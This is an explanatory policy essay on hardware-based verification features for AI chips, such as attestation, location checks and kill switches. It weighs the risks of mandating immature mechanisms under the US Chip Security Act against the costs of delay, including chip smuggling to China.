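# Risks of rushing immature verification hardware into AI chips

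## What on-chip verification is and what chip makers are now being asked to do

On-chip verification means building features into an AI chip, or into the software closest to its circuits, that let an outside party check which chip it is, where it is, or what work it is doing. US lawmakers want such features to help catch smuggled chips, and some researchers want them so that rival states could one day check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Many in both groups want them soon. Critics of moving quickly worry that rushed mechanisms may contain flaws that attackers can exploit, or may make chips slower or more expensive. They also worry that a poor first design may become a standard that is hard to replace, and that buyers who suspect a hidden control may stop trusting the chips. They conclude that a bad early version would discredit verification itself, leaving few governments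 or companies willing to adopt a sound mechanism some years later.

How much force this has depends a good deal on which parts of a chip anyone can still repair after the sale.

### What the factory fixes

Data centres train and run AI models on graphics processors (GPUs) and similar accelerators. The circuits in these chips cannot be changed after manufacture, so a designer who later finds a mistake can only work around it in software or correct it in the next production run. These circuits include a small read-only memory that holds the boot code, the first instructions the chip runs when it gets power. Designers make this code unchangeable so that an attacker who takes over everything else on the machine still cannot rewrite it.

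During production, the maker permanently writes data into each chip by burning out microscopic links called fuses. This is a common way to give each chip its own secret key, a long random number. Makers often leave some fuses intact to burn later, for example to make a chip refuse an old, faulty version of its firmware.

Firmware is low-level software that a device stores and runs beneath the operating system. The maker signs each version, the boot code checks the signature before starting the firmware, and the maker can update it after the sale. The driver sits above the firmware and is a program on the host computer that passes work to the chip. The computer's owner can replace the driver, so a verifier who distrusts the owner cannot rely on information that comes only from the driver.

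Engineers call a chip's boot code, its keys and the circuits that guard them its root of trust, because the chip's other security checks depend on them. While the root of trust is secure, the maker can fix many flaws in the layers that depend on it. If someone extracts the key, even a chip's report that it has installed a security update proves little, because the thief can imitate an updated chip. The maker can fix a faulty location check in firmware with an update, but only on chips whose owners install it, and smugglers have a strong reason not to. A faulty check in the silicon remains until the chip is retired.

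### How attestation works

Many proposals for on-chip verification build on attestation, in which the chip signs a report of its identity and loaded software with a key it holds, so that a remote party can check the report.

1. At the factory the chip receives a private key, and the maker records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from the private one, but cannot work out the private key from it. The maker issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine chip of a given model.
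2. When the chip starts, it measures the firmware before running it. The measurement is a hash, a short string that the chip computes from the whole file and that comes out different if even one bit of the file changes. The chip stores the hash where later software cannot overwrite it.
3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip joins the challenge to the stored measurements and signs the whole, either with its private key or with a temporary key that the private key vouches for.
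5. The verifier checks that the certificate comes from the maker and that the maker has not revoked it, that the signature fits the public key, that the challenge is the one just sent, and that the measurements match firmware versions the maker has listed as good.

The challenge prevents an owner from recording one valid response and replaying it for years. The measurement reveals altered firmware, and the certificate rules out a made-up chip.

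A valid reply shows only that whatever holds this chip's key answered just now and reported this firmware. It does not show what the chip is computing or where it is. The verifier needs another signal to locate the chip, such as how long the reply took to arrive. The check also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracts the key can answer any challenge from any computer and report whatever measurements the verifier expects.

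Attestation is already used commercially. Cloud companies rent customers with private data a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. In this service, called confidential computing, a careful customer requests attestation first and sends the data only if the reply checks out. In *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page supporting the US bill of that name, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this as proof that the technology is ready, because modern GPUs support remote attestation, Nvidia markets it, and major cloud providers use it. The Fund concludes that a location check would extend the existing system through a software update and add no new hardware vulnerability. The Fund is right about current use, but the existing service protects a customer from a cloud operator. A location check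 would use the same parts for a different job, catching an owner who means to deceive.

### Reporting and restricting

Hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is the general term for any feature that uses a chip's hardware security to report on the chip's use or to restrict it, which are very different functions.

A reporting feature supplies evidence and leaves the chip running. If a chip exported to Malaysia stops replying, or replies from somewhere else, people decide what to do, perhaps starting with a phone call, then an inspection or a refused export licence. An enforcing feature restricts or disables the chip itself. A kill switch lets someone disable the chip remotely, and a geofence stops it working outside a permitted area. Other designs would let the chip run only while it holds a current licence, a signed permission that expires.

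A faulty report can let a smuggler go unnoticed or force an honest customer to explain a false alarm, while a faulty restriction can halt that customer's whole cluster, and an attacker who gains control of the restriction can halt the cluster deliberately. Reporting also carries risk because it adds functions that an attacker may abuse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this argument about location checks in particular, warning that the resulting weaknesses could compromise the systems the chips power, both in the United States and in allied countries. The two kinds of feature are also less distinct than their definitions suggest, because a maker that learns a chip has moved could refuse to update or repair it, which punishes the owner even though the chip itself restricts nothing.

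### Whom the check has to withstand

Ordinary data-centre security protects the owner of the machines. Attackers come in over the network, rent space on the same hardware, or perhaps bribe an employee, and the owner's locks and guards keep most people away from the equipment. Confidential computing also treats the operator as untrusted, but the operator is usually a company with a reputation and contracts to lose, and few customers expect it to cut open a chip in a laboratory.

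In export enforcement, the government wants to know whether a chip that it allowed to go to one buyer has ended up with another, so the suspect is the chip's owner, who has physical possession of it. The owner can take as long as they like, practise on several chips and ruin some, and disconnect the chip from any network that could deliver a verification challenge. They never agreed to help beyond whatever they signed when they bought the chip. If they are acting for a state, they may have access to its laboratories. But the verifier needs to know only roughly where chips are and can tolerate some error, and a chip that stops responding is itself a lead.

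In mutual verification, rival states each consent to monitoring under an agreement. Consent helps because inspectors can visit, count machines and seal rooms. But verification is usually harder than in export enforcement, because an agreement might limit what the chips compute, and knowing their location doesn't show that. The stakes of cheating are also higher, and a government that cheats can spend in proportion. A Chinese inspector given a signed report from an American chip also has to consider whether the American maker or the American government can forge the signature, and the host has to consider whether the monitoring feature is spying on it. A root of trust that one side's company designed and certified is adequate for one state's export enforcement but not for mutual verification.

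A mechanism can therefore be ready for one of these uses long before it is ready for the other, and a failure in export enforcement would not by itself show that mutual verification cannot work. The objection depends on the assumption that governments and buyers would draw that conclusion anyway.

### The Chip Security Act

The current example comes from export enforcement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House on 15 May 2025 with seven co-sponsors, four of them Democrats. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas sponsors a companion bill in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the House bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security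 Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the country is to export advanced chips, it needs confidence that they do not reach the Chinese military.

By 11 November, the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year, contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House had approved its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Much of the autumn's urgency was political, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The roundup also describes lawmakers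 circulating revised wording for several chip bills at once.

On Thursday 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act into the final defence package, according to people familiar with the talks cited by the journalist Maggie Eastland. They said that the chip bills had changed little and that the package might appear within days. As of 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law, because the leaders had not released the final text and both chambers still had to pass it. Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible through an industry group, but that same week it announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to run its own tracking software.

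Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a full version of the Act that he offered for the House defence bill on 28 June, shows in detail what the law would probably require, though the final wording may differ. It covers advanced data-centre chips, and computers that contain them, when they are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, but not chips inside the United States. The text does not specify which companies must comply, and directs the Secretary of Commerce to seek public comment on guidance that would clarify this. It does not direct the Secretary to apply the mechanism requirements to contract manufacturers that only fabricate chips to other companies' designs, though the Secretary may demand information for a record of exported chips from anyone involved in their design, manufacture, sale or export.

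The central duty is that each such product must have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether it has gone illegally to a destination of concern, a class that takes in every country under a US arms embargo. The definition names these methods:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic confirmations that every chip is accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, a subsidiary of one, or another body that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable, where the American company keeps continuous control of the chips through repair and disposal;
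- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, by means of software or firmware;
- any other mechanism or combination that the Secretary judges able to show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The bill confusingly calls the confirmations "attestations", but they are statements by people and are not signed by a key in a chip. The audits do not require anything of the chip either, so an exporter might satisfy the Act without any on-chip verification. The Secretary may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points to these routes for data centres that have no outside network connection and so could not answer a remote challenge.

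Congress has softened the demand over successive drafts. The Senate bill, as the U.S. Congress first printed it, gave the Secretary 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), changed 180 days to one year and "outfitted with" to "secured by". It also included workload verification and ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips among the methods for the Secretary to study. Huizenga's June 2026 text lists neither, and its main duty refers to diversion instead of location.

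The timetable in the June text starts on the day the President signs. The dates in the last column are based on an assumed signature in the second half of December 2026.

| Time after signature | What the Secretary of Commerce must or may do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Begin an assessment of possible mechanisms and their costs | December 2026 |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms to propose | July 2027 |
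| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations | September 2027 |
| One year | Issue the final rule and require the mechanisms | December 2027 |
| Two years, then yearly for three more | Assess enhanced mechanisms and report on them | From December 2028 |
| Up to two years after an assessment | May require the enhanced mechanisms | By December 2030 for the first round |

*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for the version that the committee approved in March, puts the government's extra work at the equivalent of ten full-time employees and $12 million over 2026 to 2031. A staff that small could hardly inspect foreign data centres, so most of the checking would fall to exporters and their customers. The estimate excludes what chip makers would spend on the mechanisms, because conditions on an export licence do not count as mandates under the statute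 that CBO applies.

Under the heading "Rules of construction", the Act provides that nothing in it may be construed to direct the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. The same sentence covers mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity; the July 2025 draft did not include "meaningfully". A separate item keeps the Act from mandating location verification that needs physical changes to hardware.

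The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the Act's limits when it writes that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. The clause means only that the Act does not require them. A maker could still build a kill switch, and another item in the same list preserves any other enforcement authority the Secretary has under existing law. The Fund's assurance that location data stays with companies unless there is a problem to report also fits the June text poorly, since the Secretary may keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip sent abroad. Still, on a fair reading, the Act is a reporting measure and does not require the enforcement features that most alarm its critics.

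The bill does not require immature hardware in its first year. The initial rule may use only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Under the 2025 draft, the Secretary "shall" later move to enhanced mechanisms if any prove suitable, but the current text changes this to "may". The order of the studies is a stronger reason to worry about haste. The initial assessment must cover costs and technical feasibility, and the Secretary must consult security experts, but no clause requires a pilot or an adversarial test before the final rule. Only the assessment of enhancements, due two years after signature, must analyze the effect on chip performance, the new vulnerabilities a mechanism might introduce, and the cost of defeating it at scale. By then the first mechanisms could have been in use for a year.

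## The case for waiting until the hardware is ready

Two groups want lawmakers and chip makers to wait until verification features are properly tested. One wants verification to succeed and fears that a weak first version would hurt its chances. The other, mostly chip makers' trade associations and organisations close to them, opposes a legal requirement for the features. Both object to haste, but an early failure would harm them in different ways, so their arguments depend on different facts.

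### Supporters who fear a bad start

The main text in favor of waiting is Lennart Heim's post on the limits of hardware-enabled mechanisms. Heim does not oppose these mechanisms in general. According to his Lawfare biography, he led work at the Centre for the Governance of AI on compute governance, the study of how governments can use computing hardware to steer AI. He warns against "premature confident advocacy", in which supporters tell policymakers that a mechanism will work before anyone has established what it has to withstand.

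Heim wants advocates to start from a threat model, which describes who will try to defeat the mechanism, with what resources and for what purpose. They should use it to work out which fact the verifier must be able to rely on and how sure the verifier has to be. Only then should they choose a mechanism and check that it gives this assurance against this attacker.

It matters whether advocates start from the purpose or the mechanism, because catching smugglers and checking a rival government's compliance require different assurances. An advocate who starts from the mechanism can easily miss this difference and may promote a location check to officials as a first step towards a treaty limiting training runs, although no location check could reveal a forbidden run on undeclared chips.

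The Chip Security Act departs from Heim's sequence by requiring the first mechanisms before any study of the cost of defeating them is due.

Heim also asks what hardware adds over software or existing controls. The answer depends on the attacker. An honest customer will run tracking software on the host computer, and a special chip would not make that customer's reports more accurate. A smuggler controls that software, so a reply signed inside the chip is much better evidence, but existing data-centre GPUs can already sign one. New circuits help only against an owner who can defeat the firmware but not the new circuits. If a state laboratory can break both, the maker has paid for a redesign that does not help the verifier. Advocates of new hardware therefore have to show that enough attackers fall between the smuggler and the state laboratory in skill to justify the expense.

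The hardware also has to be compared with inspections, and here it has an advantage. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a location check that could let owners show cheaply that they still have their chips. An auditor has to travel to each site and count the chips, while a server can query thousands of them every day.

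Some supporters of verification doubt that rival states need new chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes equipment that could in principle be built from off-the-shelf parts and added to existing AI hardware. Guards, access controls and inspections ensure that the devices are wired correctly, so inspectors don't need to examine the silicon closely. Hardware signing keys and tamper-evident seals add further protection, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. This answers Heim's question well for states that have agreed to monitoring, but it doesn't help against smuggling, because the design needs a host who lets the inspectors in.

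The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, is similarly cautious about trusted execution environments. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* is partly for readers dealing with an enthusiastic security official who thinks these environments solve every problem of trust, and also for readers whose colleagues dismiss the technology outright.

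The supporters' own list of unsolved problems is the best evidence that the more ambitious designs are not ready. O'Gara and colleagues drew theirs from a workshop in August 2024 that brought together specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They describe possible attacks and open research questions for each of four kinds of mechanism: verifiable reports on training, checks on how chips are connected, location verification and offline licensing. Among the problems common to all four are:

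- protecting the hardware against physical tampering, possibly by states;
- keeping owners' private data and trade secrets from leaking;
- adapting to the many ways in which developers arrange their chips;
- the cost, the effect on operations and the lead time before large-scale use.

O'Gara and colleagues add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the mechanisms before relaxing any export controls in return. One of the paper's three lead authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund now campaigns for the Chip Security Act. The two positions are consistent because the Fund is asking for a location check through a software update, one of the least demanding of these mechanisms. O'Gara and colleagues also caution against waiting too long. Changes to chips take years to reach production, so they want researchers to prepare tools in advance that governments can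 later choose whether to use.

### Opponents of a mandate

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the main trade body of American chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act. SIA president John Neuffer said in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that members could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing costly and unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

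Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) would have to build these features and sell chips that contain them. The SIA's *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO* (2026) puts its membership at 99 per cent of the US industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign chip firms. Lisa Su, the head of AMD, chairs its board this year, and the SIA's *Board of Directors* for 2025 also included executives from Nvidia, Intel and Broadcom.

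Neuffer's phrase "on-chip mechanisms" describes the Act less accurately than when he used it. Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the text the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved later that month also allows on-site inspections. The objection applies fully only if the department chooses a method that runs on the chip.

The association and six other trade bodies had made the industry's case at greater length in a July 2025 letter to the committee's leaders. They argued that a demonstration in a controlled setting proves little about tens of millions of chips and servers worldwide. They also pointed to data centres without a reliable internet connection. Offenders could rent restricted chips from abroad, or travel to them, without moving any hardware. The associations asked Congress to give enforcement agencies more resources first and to legislate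 technical requirements only as a last resort. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that evaluates security technologies, to lead a review of feasibility and standards before any requirement became law.

Such a review is sensible and would supply much of what Heim's reasoning requires. But the associations set no deadline for it and did not say what result would persuade them to accept a requirement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the demand for more study a delay tactic. Supporters of the Act also call the objection circular, since nobody can prove that a feature works at scale before it is used at scale.

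The claim that the features may be infeasible has weakened since March. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the evidence is one politician's memory of a conversation. Even if he is right, smugglers might still be able to fool a location check that Nvidia builds, so "untested" remains a fair description.

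The most detailed security argument comes from Luke O'Grady's analysis of the Act, as first introduced, for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. O'Grady notes that makers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so an attacker who learned to exploit the location feature could locate chips in American and allied military systems, government offices and critical infrastructure. If the feature could also disable chips, the attacker could shut those systems down, and people could die if hospitals or safety equipment depended on them and had no backup. Older chips might keep the flaw after Congress or the makers had corrected newer ones, leaving security teams with more ageing equipment to protect.

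O'Grady's warning about disabling chips was based on a study clause that is no longer in the June 2026 text. Chip locations could still leak, but the extent of that risk depends on the design. A maker could load location firmware only onto exported chips, so American systems would not be exposed. New circuits, however, would probably go into every chip because a separate production design is expensive.

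O'Grady also argues that the checks would not work well, because owners can easily falsify a location the device reports and timing methods are often unreliable for finding a precise position. The imprecision matters little for export enforcement, which usually needs only the country. His Singapore example is more troublesome, because even a perfectly accurate location would not show whether a server there belongs to Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company that is training a model on it.

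The Center has close ties to the industry. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations and business leagues, and it hosts the Cybersecurity Coalition, one of the seven bodies that signed the July 2025 letter. The coalition, then called the Coalition for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, listed Intel, Cisco, Microsoft and Oracle among its founding members in *Leading Cybersecurity Technology Providers Launch Coalition To Address Critical Policy Issues* (2016). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Board Members* lists people from Cisco and the security company Zscaler, along with two academics, one of whom is a former Intel lawyer. The Center's director and deputy director also work for the law firm Venable. The Center does not name its funders on its public pages about its board and initiatives. The analysis and the letter should therefore not count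 as two independent opinions, although outside engineers can check the Center's security claims regardless of who funds its work.

People outside the industry also worry about trust. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warned in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that badly calibrated policies of this kind could erode the trust on which American dominance in chips depends. *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in the Indian technology magazine DQ India, accepts that companies have sound commercial reasons to verify locations but objects that a government mandate would make American technology look like an arm of the state. On that view, even a flawless mechanism could do harm if Washington required it. This worry also helps explain why Nvidia has publicly insisted that its chips contain no backdoors.

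### The argument as numbered premises

Neither group sets out the whole case for waiting step by step. Put together, their concerns make this argument:

1. The first mechanisms that makers ship will contain serious flaws.
2. Attackers or researchers will find those flaws.
3. Makers will be unable to repair them cheaply in chips they have already sold.
4. The public failure will lower support for later and better designs.
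5. The harm from that lost support will exceed whatever good the early mechanisms do.

If all five are true, governments should wait. The flaws have to be serious, because almost every complex chip has some flaw and most do no great damage. They also have to become public for support to fall. A state that finds a weakness may keep it secret and use it for years, so verification would keep its good reputation while the verifier relied on false reports. That might be worse than a scandal, but it is a different harm from the loss of support.

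The argument made by supporters such as Heim depends on every premise. If failure did not reduce later support, they could learn from a weak first version and improve it. The trade associations do not need the claim about later support, because they are not trying to protect a future verification regime. They need only show that the harm to speed, sales or the security of American users would outweigh the benefits. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law does offer evidence that failure reduces later support. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that lost its backers in the 1990s after a researcher exposed a flaw.

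| Claim | Supporters who fear a bad start | Opponents of a mandate | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early designs will have serious flaws | Need it | Need it for the security objection | Whether added features open new security holes |
| Someone will find the flaws | Need it | Need it for the security objection | Whether the hardware can resist tampering by a state; What pilots and red-team tests can settle beforehand |
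| Makers cannot repair them cheaply | Need it | Strengthens the security objection | What can be changed after the chips have shipped |
| Failure lowers support for later designs | Need it | Do not need it | Whether failed monitoring technologies set back later verification |
| The loss exceeds the early gain | Need it, counting lost verification | Need it, counting lost sales and security | How bad an early failure must be for waiting to be better |
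| The features make chips slower or dearer | Do not need it | Need it for the cost objection | What the features cost in speed, money and engineering time |
| Buyers will distrust the chips | Do not need it | Need it for the sales objection | Whether required features make buyers distrust the chips |

The argument also assumes that waiting will produce better hardware. It will if companies and governments spend the time on research, attacks by friendly testers and trials with willing customers. If nobody pays for that work until a law sets a deadline, the first mechanisms will arrive a few years later with much the same flaws, and makers will have sold several more generations of chips that lack these mechanisms.

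## The case for acting before the hardware is ready

Most people who want governments to act now accept that the hardware is unfinished, but they argue that waiting also does harm, some of it permanent. They say that the power to require features in chips may not last, that opponents demand a level of proof no new feature could meet, that chip makers can already do what the Chip Security Act asks, and that smugglers keep moving chips to China. These arguments support an early location check, but they give much less support to rushing to build new circuits.

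### The narrowing window

TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced AI chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other manufacturers near the frontier. Most of these chips depend on American designs or technology, so Washington can set conditions that buyers have little choice but to accept. It loses that leverage once a rival sells comparable chips without verification features. Meanwhile, the stock of chips that lack these features keeps growing, and those chips stay in use for years.

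Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, tries to estimate when the hardware will be ready. Ansari, who works on computing at the University of Chester, rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware on a four-point scale of readiness. These include inspections and customs records as well as chip features such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a proposed tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that could check many different rules.

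| Class | Meaning | Entries | Examples that rely on features in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A functional prototype or production system exists | 8 | None |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | 7 | Location tracking by software; attestation using today's commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | 8 | Counting a chip's computations; FlexHEG; off-switches |
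| Speculative | A concept with no clear route to a product | 3 | Limits on chip-to-chip networking built into the chip |

The entries add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear in two classes, depending on the version. Ansari based the ratings on published work and did not survey experts, and secret work inside chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along. Everything in the first row works from outside the chip, through means such as cloud billing records, power meters and inspections. The features that a treaty limiting AI training would need most do not have a prototype yet.

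Ansari uses an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip mechanism, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Work that began in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, would therefore finish between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari estimates that the window will close around 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and around 2036 on optimistic ones. The fastest schedule would finish a few months before the earlier date, and the slowest about two years after it. If two more years of study delayed the start to 2028, the work would finish between late 2033 and spring 2036. Even the fastest schedule would then miss the earlier date, and the slowest would leave almost no time before the later one.

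The window's closing dates are uncertain, though, because they represent scenarios and the studies Ansari cites on Chinese chip-making disagree widely. Some place China generations behind in key equipment, while others find recent Chinese chips close to Western designs. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up the rival's own industry, so using the leverage too aggressively could shorten the window.

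Of the three trends behind the dates, only the spread of chip-making reduces a government's power to require features. The other two, more efficient algorithms and training spread across distant sites, make the features less useful once installed. The US Commerce Department once invited comment on limiting a chip's connections outside an approved group to less than one gigabyte per second. Developers have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by current standards, but a limit built into the hardware would already be becoming less useful before most chips had it. Given these two trends, an early design may simply go out of date sooner.

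*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives shorter times than Ansari. Its figures cover both designing a measure and putting it in place.

| Measure | Years | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 | High |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies | 2–4 | High |
| Trusted execution environments for AI chips | 1–4 | Medium |
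| FlexHEG | 2–5 | Medium |
| Data centre trusted by both sides, for re-running samples of declared training | 1–6 | Medium |

Scher and Thiergart assume political will on the scale of the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. With today's level of effort, everything would presumably take longer, which strengthens the case for starting early. But they also think engineers could add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to chips already in use within one to three years. If that is right, states that agree to monitoring need not wait for a new generation of chips to spread, and missing the next design cycle would matter less to them than Ansari's dates imply. Smugglers, however, would be very unlikely to submit their chips for retrofitting.

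Neither source concludes that lawmakers should require unready hardware. Ansari warns that rules which treat unfinished mechanisms as if they existed would be unenforceable and would damage regulators' credibility, and recommends funding the research instead. Scher and Thiergart list FlexHEG among the projects that need years of work in advance. A short window is a good reason to begin that work this year and to require a feature only once it works.

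Advocates of a mandate fairly point out that research alone does not put verification features into chips. The four years a feature needs to spread begin only when a maker starts selling chips with it, and a maker may never do so unless required to by law. A law could address this with a requirement that takes effect once a design has passed stated tests. Makers would then have a reason to develop the feature, and nobody would have to use a design that failed.

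The location check in the Chip Security Act largely avoids the timing problem because it can run in firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that chipmakers might be able to introduce the check in as little as six months, compared with two to three years for a major change to a chip's architecture. Scher and Thiergart consider a more capable opponent, a state that might extract a chip's signing key, which probably explains why they estimate two to four years for much the same check.

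### Who has to prove what

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls the trade associations' position a Catch-22. That is a fair description of their July 2025 demand that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it is required.

The demand combines two questions that need different tests, however. The first is whether the checks would run smoothly on millions of chips, including during network failures and in data centres with unusual layouts. Only large-scale use can fully answer this, though a trial with a few willing cloud companies or in a single region would reveal most of the problems. The second is whether an owner can cheat, which some capable attackers can test with a handful of chips. If a laboratory extracts the key from one chip, it has a method to try on every chip of that model. The associations therefore cannot use the lack of deployment as an excuse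 for not testing security, and the Fund cannot treat deployment as the only way to learn. Deployment might not even reveal cheating, because a successful fake looks exactly like compliance.

Much of the technology is already in use, but by owners who want it to work. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Researchers have also demonstrated a location check that times the replies of Nvidia's H100 chips. These cases show that the idea is neither new nor untried, but they provide little information about how it would work with an owner who is lying.

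The Fund could take its argument further. Chipmakers sign their firmware, so outsiders cannot test a new firmware check on real chips without a maker's help. Outsiders did manage the H100 demonstration using attestation features already on sale, but a company that withholds help with deeper checks has weak grounds for complaining that nobody has tested them.

### What Nvidia can already do

Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's private reaction to the Act was "of course we can do this." His account is unconfirmed, and as a co-sponsor he has an interest in the answer, so it does not settle whether the checks are feasible. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, he also said he had not asked why the company does not adopt tracking voluntarily if it is technically possible.

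It is also unclear what the representatives thought they were agreeing to. The Act accepts site inspections and company confirmations as well as signals from the chip, and any large exporter could say "of course" to an inventory. Foster's story is evidence that Nvidia does not privately regard the Act as impossible to obey, which contradicts its trade association's public position.

Nvidia's public conduct is better evidence. It will now require some cloud customers abroad to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which verifies which chips they have and where, for use in Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that, according to the company, the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is far beyond a laboratory demonstration, though it is a small share of a world stock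 that Scher and Thiergart put in the low millions two years earlier.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot by itself identify smuggled chips. The customer runs the tool and uses the results to satisfy an auditor. An honest cloud company in Malaysia can prove that its chips are still there, and a dishonest one has to explain why it can't, but the tool won't locate chips that have already reached a warehouse in Shanghai. Nvidia had resisted tighter controls for years, and it announced the requirement in the same week that its chief executive was due to face Congress. The timing suggests that political pressure can get a chip maker to act before a law passes, which gives some support to the case for a deadline.

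Foster plans a stricter proposal for next year, under which each advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Ansari classes hardware-enforced licensing as still requiring research, so even the most generous reading of the Nvidia conversation does not show that it is ready.

### What delay costs

The most recent count of diverted chips comes from C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade. It searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, and found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

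The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled to China in 2024 alone. That value is at least 300 times what C4ADS traced. The two figures are compatible, since C4ADS counted only chips named in documents and says that its findings almost certainly understate the total. Still, the case for urgency depends mostly on the Action Fund's estimate, not on the minimum that C4ADS documented.

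The largest sums tied to named companies are even less certain. C4ADS estimates that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, imported $4.6 billion of chips from 2022 to 2025, but nobody has shown how much of that went to China. The Justice Department now leads the investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and Megaspeed says it complies with the law. A headline on the technology site Wccftech refers to an alleged scheme that moved $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China in Supermicro servers and used fake servers. If smugglers did use fake servers to fool a count, that would support using signed replies, which a fake server cannot produce.

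Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was "insignificant" compared with the computing capacity China already has. That comparison leaves out quality, and smugglers target the chips that China cannot buy legally. Legal supply is also shrinking, which will probably make smuggling more profitable. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip its licences allowed.

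A recent case shows how an early location check could help. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said on 30 November that servers reportedly found in Shanghai, containing Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late in 2025. If the servers had been checked every few weeks, they would have replied too slowly to be in Malaysia or not replied at all, and investigators would have had a lead months before the press did. The shipments that C4ADS traced through third countries fit the same pattern. A rough and somewhat fallible check is useful against this kind of smuggling, and each year without one lets more chips through.

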